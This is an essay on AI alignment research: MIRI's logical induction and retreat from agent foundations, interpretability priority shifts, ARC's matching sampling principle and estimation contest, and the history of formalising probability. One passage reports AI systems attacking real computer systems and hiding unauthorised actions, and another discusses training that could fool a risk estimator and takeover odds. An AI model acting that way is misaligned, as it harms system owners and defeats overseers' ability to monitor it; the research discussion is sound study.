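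*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, defines reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements using an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so its price can serve as a probability. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell by fixed rules that a computer can run reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices count as reasonable if no such trader can exploit them.

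For example, suppose that about one in ten very distant digits of π is a 7, and that there is no quick way to predict which ones. A share in the statement that a particular one of these digits is a 7 is then worth ten cents on average. If such shares kept selling for five cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them. Reasonable prices must therefore approach ten cents long before anyone has calculated the digits. Lakatos would have called this work progressive, because one condition about traders implies many properties that researchers had wanted separately, such as long-run consistency between related statements.

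Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the condition. Each day it takes a longer list of possible traders, combines them into one, and searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The condition also covers only the long run, so prices can be bad on any particular day. ARC's matching sampling principle is stricter on this point, because it specifies how accurate an estimate must be for a given amount of computation.

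MIRI's work was hard for outsiders to assess. For its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy examined five recent results that MIRI had put forward as among its best, including an early, unpublished version of logical induction. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

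MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from the review about MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative. A programme can be in this position through no fault of its own, but its funders then have to rely on trust.

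Funding for MIRI's research depended heavily on which expert a funder happened to ask. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, having considered about $1.5 million a year for two years. Christiano, one of its advisers that year, had tended to be the most optimistic of them. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*). On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it had decided only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

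### What MIRI gave up, and why

MIRI's later statements, which people often cite as proof that agent foundations failed, concern different lines of research. MIRI (2016) had already announced that it would split its time between agent foundations and a new machine learning agenda. In 2017 it began a third, mostly private line of research with highly informal goals, such as finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and identifying parts of cognition that could be very transparent.

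MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) contains the best-known admission of failure, which is about the research directions begun in 2017. Nate Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In the same document, MIRI described new agent foundations work by Garrabrant as some of its most interesting public research of the year. When a forum user took the statement to mean that MIRI was abandoning agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that it was still pursuing that work.

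MIRI moved away from agent foundations more slowly. MIRI (2024) dates the start of its wider retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. The agent foundations team stayed the same size during 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In January 2024 the institute ranked policy and communications above research. That June, it announced that the team would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such research would produce "significant results within the relevant timeframes".

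Missing definitions explain little of why the agent foundations programme lost its sponsors, since its researchers had found a precise definition for one of their main informal targets. The stated reason was a lack of time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AI would reach general human ability in nine years. Lack of time is hard to separate from difficulty, since an easier problem would have needed fewer years.

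Relevance was a further problem. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed in 2016 that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Logical induction defines ideal reasoning for an imaginary market, and developers cannot use it to predict what a trained network will do. This criticism applies less to ARC, because it studies the kind of network that developers train, but the problem of time applies to it fully.

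The research directions MIRI began in 2017 fit the worry about drift much better, because they had informal goals and few outside judges. In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making "steady progress" on them but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later its leaders had lost hope. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor implementation, the difficulty of the field or a flaw in the underlying theory. With a clear criterion for success, MIRI might at least have learned which part had failed. The institute spent several years and a good deal of money, and other researchers can't tell from the outcome which of its ideas to avoid.

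In one respect, though, this is evidence against the strongest fears. MIRI said publicly that the project had largely failed, rather than moving the goal until the work looked successful, and told donors that it wasn't holding a formal fundraiser that winter. People inside a programme can notice that it isn't working even if they have no formal definition of success. ARC's funders have to decide whether they want to depend on ARC's researchers noticing.

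Some people think MIRI gave up on theory too soon. In the discussion under the January 2024 statement, one reader argued that conceptual progress is often invisible until it is finished. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and then Einstein's theory made the search unnecessary. Slow progress doesn't prove failure, but a programme that is making no progress can look the same for years, so the argument doesn't help anyone choose which obscure project to support.

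### Anthropic changes its priorities

Lack of time has also changed the plans of a much larger research group. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studies what happens inside neural networks, and for years it aimed mainly to understand their mechanisms fully. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding was itself an informal target, because there is no agreed point at which a network counts as fully understood.

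Lindsey's first reasons are about what Anthropic needs now. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic needs to find out why. The answers to these questions would be useful, and an investigator can find the cause of an incident, or fail to, within months.

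Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress empirically. Two leading teams have now made this choice, which is some evidence that a complete account of a network is a poor goal for people with a deadline. It is weaker evidence against ARC, because the older interpretability programme aimed to produce explanations that people could read, while ARC's advice only has to be useful to an algorithm.

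In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the prospects for understanding networks may be "far better than I'd feared". Researchers had become discouraged partly because an early image network seemed to mix unrelated things. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer made sense to them. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements in network design make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If that is right, the field spent years working around a problem that was mostly caused by its choice of example. Researchers can make this kind of mistake even with a definition, but it is harder to notice without an agreed standard for when they have understood a neuron.

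### A new price for vagueness

AI systems can now prove many conjectures that mathematicians had left open, which makes precise statements more useful. Once a conjecture is written in a formal language, an AI system can attempt it in thousands of ways, and a proof checker can reject every attempt that contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the AI system or follow its reasoning. But every term in a formal statement must have a definition, and "mechanistic" does not have one, so ARC can't ask an AI system to prove or refute the matching sampling principle.

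Vagueness would have done ARC little harm in 2022, because AI systems could have solved few open problems, however clearly stated. Now AI systems can work on precise conjectures, while vague ones have to wait for people. The change also weakens the argument that researchers should delay definitions in case they choose the wrong one. A bad definition does most harm when it takes years to discover what is wrong with it. ARC could now write down a rough definition of "mechanistic" and ask an AI system to find an algorithm that satisfies it but is obviously just sampling in disguise. If the system found one in an afternoon, ARC would learn of the flaw that day rather than years later.

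ARC has a good reply, which is that its individual problems are already precise. For example, one problem might be to estimate the average output of a random network of a given width and depth from its weights, to within a given error and using no more than a given number of operations. An AI system can look for an algorithm, and people can check the result with a proof or by comparing it with a very large sample. ARC can hand over as many such problems as it likes without defining "mechanistic", because the problems don't use the word.

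Judging an answer still depends on the undefined word. An AI system looking for the most accurate estimate will use any method the problem allows, including sampling. ARC could require the algorithm to do better than sampling, but that would still allow methods that use sampling in part. For example, an algorithm could make a rough estimate from the network's structure, run the network on a few random inputs to measure the estimate's error, and correct it by the average error. This can easily beat plain sampling, but it assumes that the errors on unseen inputs resemble those on the inputs it tried, and ARC's rule forbids that assumption. Banning the algorithm from running the network at all would go too far, because some estimators that ARC accepts check individual inputs.

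This is manageable for a single problem, because someone at ARC can read the algorithm and reject it. It is harder to solve for the principle as a whole. ARC might still be able to let an AI system test part of the principle by finding one precise property that all mechanistic estimators must have, even if some other algorithms have it too. If an AI system then proved that no algorithm with that property can match sampling on some architecture, this would show that the principle is false, even without a full definition.

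## The case for testing performance in place of a definition

An undefined word does little harm if nobody relies on it to decide whether the work has succeeded. ARC can leave "mechanistic" vague and still test whether each of its algorithms gives more accurate estimates than sampling, which anyone can run on the same network with the same amount of computation.

Sampling is a good benchmark because it is hard to beat. It works on any system one can run, requires no understanding of that system, and has a typical error that is known in advance. ARC adopted it in 2025, and Eric Neyman, who first interned there in 2022, wrote that the change had brought the fastest progress he had seen at the organisation.

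### The matching sampling principle in full

The principle has this form. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every choice of parameters θ, there is a piece of advice π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − A(c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of V(c).
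3. G is mechanistic.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The architecture, which is the network's layout without its learned numbers |
| θ | The parameters, which are those learned numbers |
| M_θ(c, x) | The output of the network with parameters θ, given two strings of bits, c and x |
| c | The context, a random string that fixes which question the estimator has to answer |
| x | The rest of the input, over which the estimator has to average |
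| A(c) | The true average output for context c, over all x |
| V(c) | The variance of the output for context c, a measure of how much it changes with x |
| π | The advice, which may depend on θ but not on c |
| ε | The tolerance: a smaller ε demands more accuracy and allows more time |
| Time(M_θ) | The time the network takes to process one input |
| O( ) | "At most a constant multiple of" |

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes 1/ε² times as much compute as one run, and the average of the outputs has an expected squared error of V(c) divided by the number of runs, or ε²V(c). If ε = 0.01 and the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, there are 10,000 runs and the variance is 0.25, so the expected squared error is 0.000025 and a typical error is about 0.005.

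The constant hidden in O( ) makes the first condition easier to meet than it looks. An estimator that always takes fifty times as long as sampling would satisfy it, even though it would be far slower in practice. The second condition can be very strict. If a network returns the same number for every x, the variance is zero and sampling finds the answer in one run, so the estimator must also be exactly right. That is possible only if the advice includes the reason the output never changes.

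### Closing the loophole in the advice

ARC's first version of the principle had no context c, so the advice could simply state the network's average output. With c, there is a separate average to estimate for each context. For example, c could be the opening of a conversation and x everything that follows, and the average could be how often the model misbehaves after that opening. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible openings, far too many for the advice to list the average for each.

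The repair works less well when there are few contexts. A table of answers for a thousand contexts would easily fit into the advice for a large network, and then only the word "mechanistic" would rule out the table.

The estimator has to be accurate on average over c, not for every c. ARC explains that c might encode a computer program for the network to run. Since the advice can't depend on c, accuracy for every c would require the estimator to predict the behavior of even the hardest programs without advice specific to them.

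ARC does not require the estimator to check that its advice is true, but the accuracy condition rules out false advice that leads to bad estimates. A more serious gap is that the principle is only a claim that good advice exists. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an explaining algorithm follows the training process and writes the advice as training proceeds. The algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time, and the estimates must be accurate on average over training runs as well as contexts. If producing the advice were as expensive as training, the total expense would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

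### Language models, half-spaces and products

ARC compared estimators with sampling before it had the principle. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce a particular rare output. Some of their methods, which still relied on running the model, searched for inputs that led to the output and then corrected for having searched. Others, the white-box methods, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to the rare cases. The search methods did better than the white-box methods, which, according to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, still beat plain sampling. ARC then moved to simpler problems that it could analyse mathematically.

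The first of these was about half-spaces, the two halves into which a flat boundary through the origin divides space. The task is to estimate what fraction of all directions lie on the chosen side of each of k boundaries, set at random angles in n dimensions. Treating the boundaries as independent gives 1/2ᵏ, which is slightly wrong because no two random boundaries are exactly perpendicular. For two boundaries, the exact fraction is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ measures how closely their directions agree. If ρ is 0.1, the fraction is about 0.266 rather than 0.25. There is no similarly simple formula for large k.

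ARC's algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. For each boundary in turn, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 on the correct side of the boundary and 0 on the other, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of limited degree. After the last boundary, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. The degree depends on how much time the algorithm is given. In 100 dimensions, with as much time as 10,000 samples would take, the degree is 2. ARC found a way to compute the closest polynomial in time close to 1/ε². The obvious method takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to compete with sampling.

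ARC's 2026 technical update *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same idea to any function that is a product of many simple random factors. One example is estimating how many ways of setting the variables in a logical formula make all its clauses true, where each clause is true if at least one of three conditions holds. Another is estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column.

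Each step of the general method multiplies in one factor and then simplifies the result, which would otherwise grow exponentially. The difficulty is deciding what to discard. ARC knows the distribution of the remaining factors, so it can work out which parts of the current function are likely to affect the final answer and keep those. The size of the most important discarded part then limits the error.

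ARC has shared these results as internal notes but has not yet written them up as a paper. The algorithms for half-spaces and logical formulas roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC has made less progress on the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. In 2025 it listed permanents among its solved problems, but that was for matrices with entries of +1 and −1, a case it now calls trivial. In that case, the terms of the sum that defines the permanent are uncorrelated, so an estimator can calculate some of them and count the rest as zero.

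### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most complete result is for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds up the products, and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The estimator receives the weights of a particular network and has to predict the network's average output when the inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

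Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the means of its neurons, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. For a Gaussian distribution all the higher ones are zero, so they measure how far a distribution departs from Gaussian. Cumulant propagation follows these numbers through the network without running it on any input. Here is the version that stops at second order:

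1. Start with the inputs, whose means are all 0, variances 1 and covariances 0.
2. Multiply by the first layer's weights. The new means, variances and covariances follow exactly from the old ones.
3. Apply the activation function, treating its inputs as Gaussian. Calculate the mean and variance of each neuron's output, and approximate the covariances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, and return the means at the end.

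Suppose a network has two inputs and two neurons in its first layer. One neuron computes 0.6 times the first input plus 0.8 times the second, and the other copies the first input. Both values have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The approximation estimates their new covariance by dividing the old one by four, which gives 0.15. A neuron in the second layer subtracts one of these outputs from the other. Its mean is 0 and its estimated variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If the difference were Gaussian, applying ReLU would give an average of 0.246.

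The true average is 0.178, so the estimate is poor. This is partly because the covariance should have been 0.180, but more because the difference isn't close to Gaussian, since it is exactly zero whenever both sums are negative, which happens about 35 per cent of the time. Both problems shrink in a wide network, where a neuron that adds up hundreds of small contributions is nearly Gaussian and the covariances between neurons are small enough to approximate much more accurately. Tracking third-order and higher cumulants corrects for the remaining error.

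Wu and colleagues proved that this works for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, as the width n (the number of neurons in each layer) grows. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The basic version matches sampling up to a constant factor. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required squared error is about 1/n² or smaller. Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to other activation functions, including ReLU.

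Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling does not get less accurate with depth, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight when K is 3.

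The most encouraging result for safety concerned rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the final step to output 1 if a neuron's input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events around a hundred times too rare to estimate usefully from that many samples, its typical error was below 30 per cent of the event's probability.

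The compute figures count arithmetic operations. Measured by actual running time, the algorithm often does worse than sampling, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise the code. Wu and colleagues also used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

The benchmark contributed directly to this result. ARC had published a form of cumulant propagation in 2022, but that version lacked essential details. The approximation that divides covariances by four also applies to a neuron's variance, where it gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. The new algorithm calculates variances exactly and makes similar corrections to higher-order cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed these corrections, the error stopped shrinking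 with width. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its researchers discovered the details only because they had set out to beat sampling. A definition of "mechanistic" would not have helped them, since the flawed version was as mechanistic as the corrected one.

### Networks that have learned something

Developers need estimates for trained networks, but ARC has shown much less about those. Training selects weights for their effect, so the cumulants that matter most may be high-order ones that the algorithm drops. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be to update the estimator's advice after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

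ARC has started with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. The signal just before the final activation function is close to a polynomial in the inputs, and its cumulants are given by an infinite sum built from the polynomial's coefficients. The advice has room for all the coefficients that the estimator needs, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. The estimator must also compute the infinite sum quickly enough. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but as of late 2025 ARC had made only partial progress on layers that are merely large.

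Very small trained networks are difficult too. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. ARC asks for a mechanistic estimate of how often a network is right.

The smallest example ARC discusses is a network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers. Its answer depends on the sign of a weighted difference between them. For some inputs the two weights differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost the same. From this, a handful of calculations gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC used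 approximate symmetries and roughly matched sampling.

The next network that ARC studied in depth has 432 parameters and picks out the second largest of ten numbers, with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out what some of its neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number up to the previous step, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. This is a sensible method, because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC built a larger network by hand on this principle that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the trained network's neurons have denser connections that ARC couldn't work out, and the approximation errors added up. ARC had no estimate of the network's accuracy that could compete with sampling, and said that finding one would be a major breakthrough.

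ARC invited others to try, and people who took up the problem online explained much more of the network. One of them was then asked for an estimate that deduced the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. So the method had to be of the right kind as well as perform well, and someone still had to decide whether it was.

### An open contest

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs online competitions, launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average output of each neuron in the network's last layer. AIcrowd counts the program's arithmetic operations and multiplies its mean squared error by the fraction of the operation budget it used, or by one half if the fraction is smaller than that. The lowest score wins. A program that exceeds the budget scores as if it had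 predicted zero for every neuron. For the final ranking, AIcrowd runs each team's chosen program on new networks, so nobody can win by tuning a program to the public ones.

The rules allow any method, including sampling. When ARC announced the contest, it said that it ultimately wanted whichever algorithm performed best, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It also encouraged contestants to use AI systems, since it was now possible to make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score. A measurable standard helps here because outsiders and their AI systems can work on the problem without first learning ARC's sense of what counts as mechanistic.

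The first results were awkward for ARC. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers used wider, shallower networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

| | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's main experiment | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
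| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

If the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, this change favours cumulant propagation by a factor of 8ᴷ, or 512 when K is 3. It also restores the ratio of depth to width at which ARC's algorithm had already beaten sampling. A benchmark can drift in this way even when its score is objective, because someone has to choose what to measure. The organisers did explain the change openly, ARC had said from the start that it expected to alter the set-up, and 16 layers is still deep enough to be a challenge. Phase 1 is evidence that sampling was the better practical choice for deep, narrow networks, whatever happens in Phase 2.

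Several entries are hard to classify. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), a Phase 1 entry, uses the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. The estimator can therefore average over the input's length exactly, and only has to estimate the average over its direction. It does this by cubature, which estimates an average from the function's values at well-chosen points. The first step is a deduction from the network's structure, while the second looks much more like sampling, even if the points are not chosen at random.

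A Phase 2 entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines two estimates, giving three-quarters of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and one-quarter to a refined form of sampling. Mixing helps because unrelated errors partly cancel. If sampling has three times the squared error of covariance propagation and their errors are independent, this mixture has a quarter less squared error than covariance propagation alone. The entrant reported an improvement of 24.85 per cent over the baseline.

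Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes, in addition to $50,000 for Phase 1, and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. One prize is for the algorithmic idea that most advances ARC's research. ARC considers the score when awarding this prize, but it also has to judge the idea, much as it would have without a contest.

### What a win over sampling can't establish

These entries confirm that a method can beat plain sampling without being mechanistic. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points more evenly than chance would, beat plain sampling by a factor of up to ten. It still relies on the sampled inputs being representative.

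Someone who cares only about performance can reply that this doesn't matter, because developers should use a mixture if it gives the best estimates. This is right for ordinary averages, and ARC agrees. But ARC wants the estimates for events too rare to observe, where the benchmark gives little protection. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion and the budget allows a million runs. An estimator that always returns zero has a smaller squared error than sampling, so it meets the principle's accuracy condition at that budget but gives no warning of the failure. The condition rules out this estimator only at budgets large enough for sampling to find the failure.

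Testers could fix this by measuring the error as a fraction of the true probability, as Wu and colleagues did in their test on rare events, because returning zero would then count as an error of 100 per cent. But the testers would need to know the true probability. Wu and colleagues could find it with billions of samples because their events were only moderately rare, whereas nobody can check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ that way. Testers could usefully build networks with a hidden failure whose probability they already know, but a failure that arises in training might look quite different.

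A developer who relies on such an estimate has to trust the method beyond the cases where anyone has checked it. A good record on easier cases is some reason for trust. However, ARC proposes to train models to minimise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and that training would also favour weights that merely made the estimate too low. The estimator's past accuracy on networks that weren't trained against it would then be a poor guide. A developer would want to know why the method can't be fooled, which the idea behind "mechanistic" is supposed to explain. Performance tests can therefore replace a definition when judging ARC's progress, but not when arguing that a finished system is safe.

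The evidence also barely tests the part of the principle that concerns advice. The problems with random half-spaces, random formulas and random networks have no learned parameters, so the advice is empty. Success on them shows that ARC can build good estimators when there is no hidden structure to explain, but it provides very little evidence about whether short advice can describe the structure that training creates, or whether anyone can find it. In 2026 Michael Winer of ARC wrote that its researchers did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He thought that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

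### Christiano's odds and time limit

Paul Christiano put numbers on these doubts in *Returning to ARC*, from the summer of 2026. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which means finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extending the method to real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't.

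Christiano gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. In its favour, mathematicians discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and explained them by hand, so perhaps a computer search that can find a network can also find its explanation. The 32-parameter network is slight evidence against this, since training it was routine but explaining it took researchers two sets of notes.

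A 10 per cent chance can still justify the work. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He thinks few other projects of similar size offer as much.

He also writes that, if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, roughly between early and mid-2027. This is a much better answer to the fear of drift than MIRI gave for its private research, because it gives outsiders a date to check. It would be better still if the post named a result that ARC must achieve by then. Matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a reasonable choice, because ARC has published the weights, the rival method and a way to measure the error, so anyone could check whether it had succeeded. Failure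 would be a good reason to lower the 10 per cent, though it would not refute the matching sampling principle.

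## How probability, computability and proof came to be defined

Success or failure on the 432-parameter network would not show whether anyone is likely to define "mechanistic". Defenders rely on precedent for that, so it matters how closely "mechanistic" resembles probability, computability and proof as they were before anyone formalized them. The three histories differ a good deal. Mathematicians had a rough definition of probability for two centuries before they replaced it. Logicians defined computability because they needed a definition to prove that a certain kind of method doesn't exist. Proof received several exact definitions, but most mathematicians kept working much as before.

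### What a good definition has to do

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with a precise one "explication", and he set four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it for the intended purposes. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws or proving theorems. It should also be simple, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity matters only once a concept has met the other three requirements.

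Carnap allowed a definition to differ from the everyday concept it replaces. One of his examples was "fish", which people once used for almost any sea animal, including whales. Zoologists excluded whales, which made their concept less similar to the everyday one but let them say far more about the animals that remained. A definition can also do well on some of Carnap's requirements and badly on others. The midpoint estimator that Christiano and colleagues constructed as a bad example is exact and simple, but nobody would accept its estimates.

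A definition can match an informal concept only as far as that concept already has boundaries. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, argues that even mathematical concepts often start out leaving some cases unsettled. He borrows the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither the facts nor past usage determines whether the word applies. For example, "mother" seemed clear until one woman could provide the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up.

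Waismann thought mathematical terms were exempt, and Shapiro's counterexample is "polyhedron". In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler noticed that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Either Euler's rule is false or a picture frame is not a polyhedron, and Shapiro argues that nothing mathematicians had said or done since Euclid settled which. Some mathematicians restricted the rule to simpler solids, while others looked for a more general rule that covered picture frames too. They learned a lot about geometry from both approaches.

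*Open Texture and Mathematics* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2021) links mathematics' resistance to open texture with the importance of rigorous proof. Nobody can yet prove theorems about mechanistic estimators in general, so "mechanistic" lacks this protection against open texture. The entries in ARC's contest that are hard to classify may have no correct classification until someone chooses one.

### Probability

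In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out by letter how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they stop a game early. In one of Pascal's examples, each player stakes 32 coins, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They stop when one has won two rounds and the other has won one. If they played another round, the leader would either win everything or be tied and entitled to 32 coins. The leader therefore has 32 coins for certain and an even chance of the other 32, so the fair share is 48.

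Pascal and Fermat worked without a definition of probability, but Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham de Moivre in 1718 defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of equally likely cases. According to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006), this definition lasted about 200 years. Mathematicians used it to derive the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities, and Bernoulli proved that in a long series of independent trials, an event's frequency is very likely to be close to its probability.

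Probability is a weaker precedent for ARC than it first appears, because mathematicians in 1850 already had a definition they could use in proofs. Critics called it circular because it relied on equally likely cases, and cases are equally likely when they have the same probability. Shafer and Vovk think the definition is defensible, but by 1900 many mathematicians were dissatisfied with it.

Paradoxes were one reason for defining probability. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that two random points on a sphere lie within a sixth of a degree of each other. The area within that distance of the first point is about 2 millionths of the sphere's surface, so the answer should be about 2 in a million. But the two points also lie on a great circle, a circle that divides the sphere in half. If we cut that circle into 2,160 arcs of a sixth of a degree, the second point is close enough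 only if it falls in one of the two arcs next to the first. That gives 2/2,160, or more than 900 in a million.

Bertrand thought both answers were equally good. Émile Borel later showed that the second is wrong. A thin bundle of great circles through the first point is shaped like the segments of an orange, narrow near that point and widest a quarter of the way round. The second point is therefore more likely to land far from the first than close to it. Experts could resolve such paradoxes, but others found it hard to know when they had counted the right cases.

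Infinity was another difficulty. In 1909 Borel published the law that the proportion of heads in an endless sequence of coin tosses converges to one half with probability 1. There are infinitely many such sequences, so nobody can calculate this probability by counting the favourable ones and dividing by the total. Borel's proof had gaps, which others filled using measure theory, a general theory of length, area and volume that he had helped to found.

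David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the time, had already called for a better foundation. The sixth problem on his 1900 list of open problems was to find axioms for the parts of physics that relied most on mathematics, with probability among the first. Progress was slow, and in 1912 Henri Poincaré still wrote that "one can hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability".

Mathematicians proposed many foundations for probability over the next three decades. Ugo Broggi, a student of Hilbert's, published axioms in 1907 but wrongly believed that a rule for adding finitely many probabilities implied the same rule for infinitely many. Sergei Bernstein began from qualitative axioms about propositions, and Richard von Mises began from frequencies in endless, irregular sequences. In 1922 Evgeny Slutsky suggested removing both "probability" and "equally likely" from the mathematics. He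 proposed assigning a number to each case and requiring that, when a case divides into smaller cases, their numbers add up to the number of the original case. Slutsky called these numbers valences and regarded probability as only one possible use for them.

Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms that mathematicians now use in 1933. He represented each event as a set of possible outcomes, and his six axioms come to this:

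1. The set of all outcomes is an event, and combining events with "or", "and" or "but not" always gives another event.
2. Every event has a probability, which is never negative.
3. The set of all outcomes has probability 1.
4. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.
5. If each event in an endless series lies inside the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then their probabilities shrink towards 0.

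Given the other axioms, the last one is equivalent to a rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. For example, if you toss a fair coin repeatedly, the first head comes on the first toss with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4, on the third with probability 1/8, and so on. These add up to 1, so a head will eventually appear with probability 1. Kolmogorov admitted that it was "hardly possible to explain its empirical meaning" and adopted the axiom because it had proved useful, so in Carnap's terms he chose it for fruitfulness rather than similarity.

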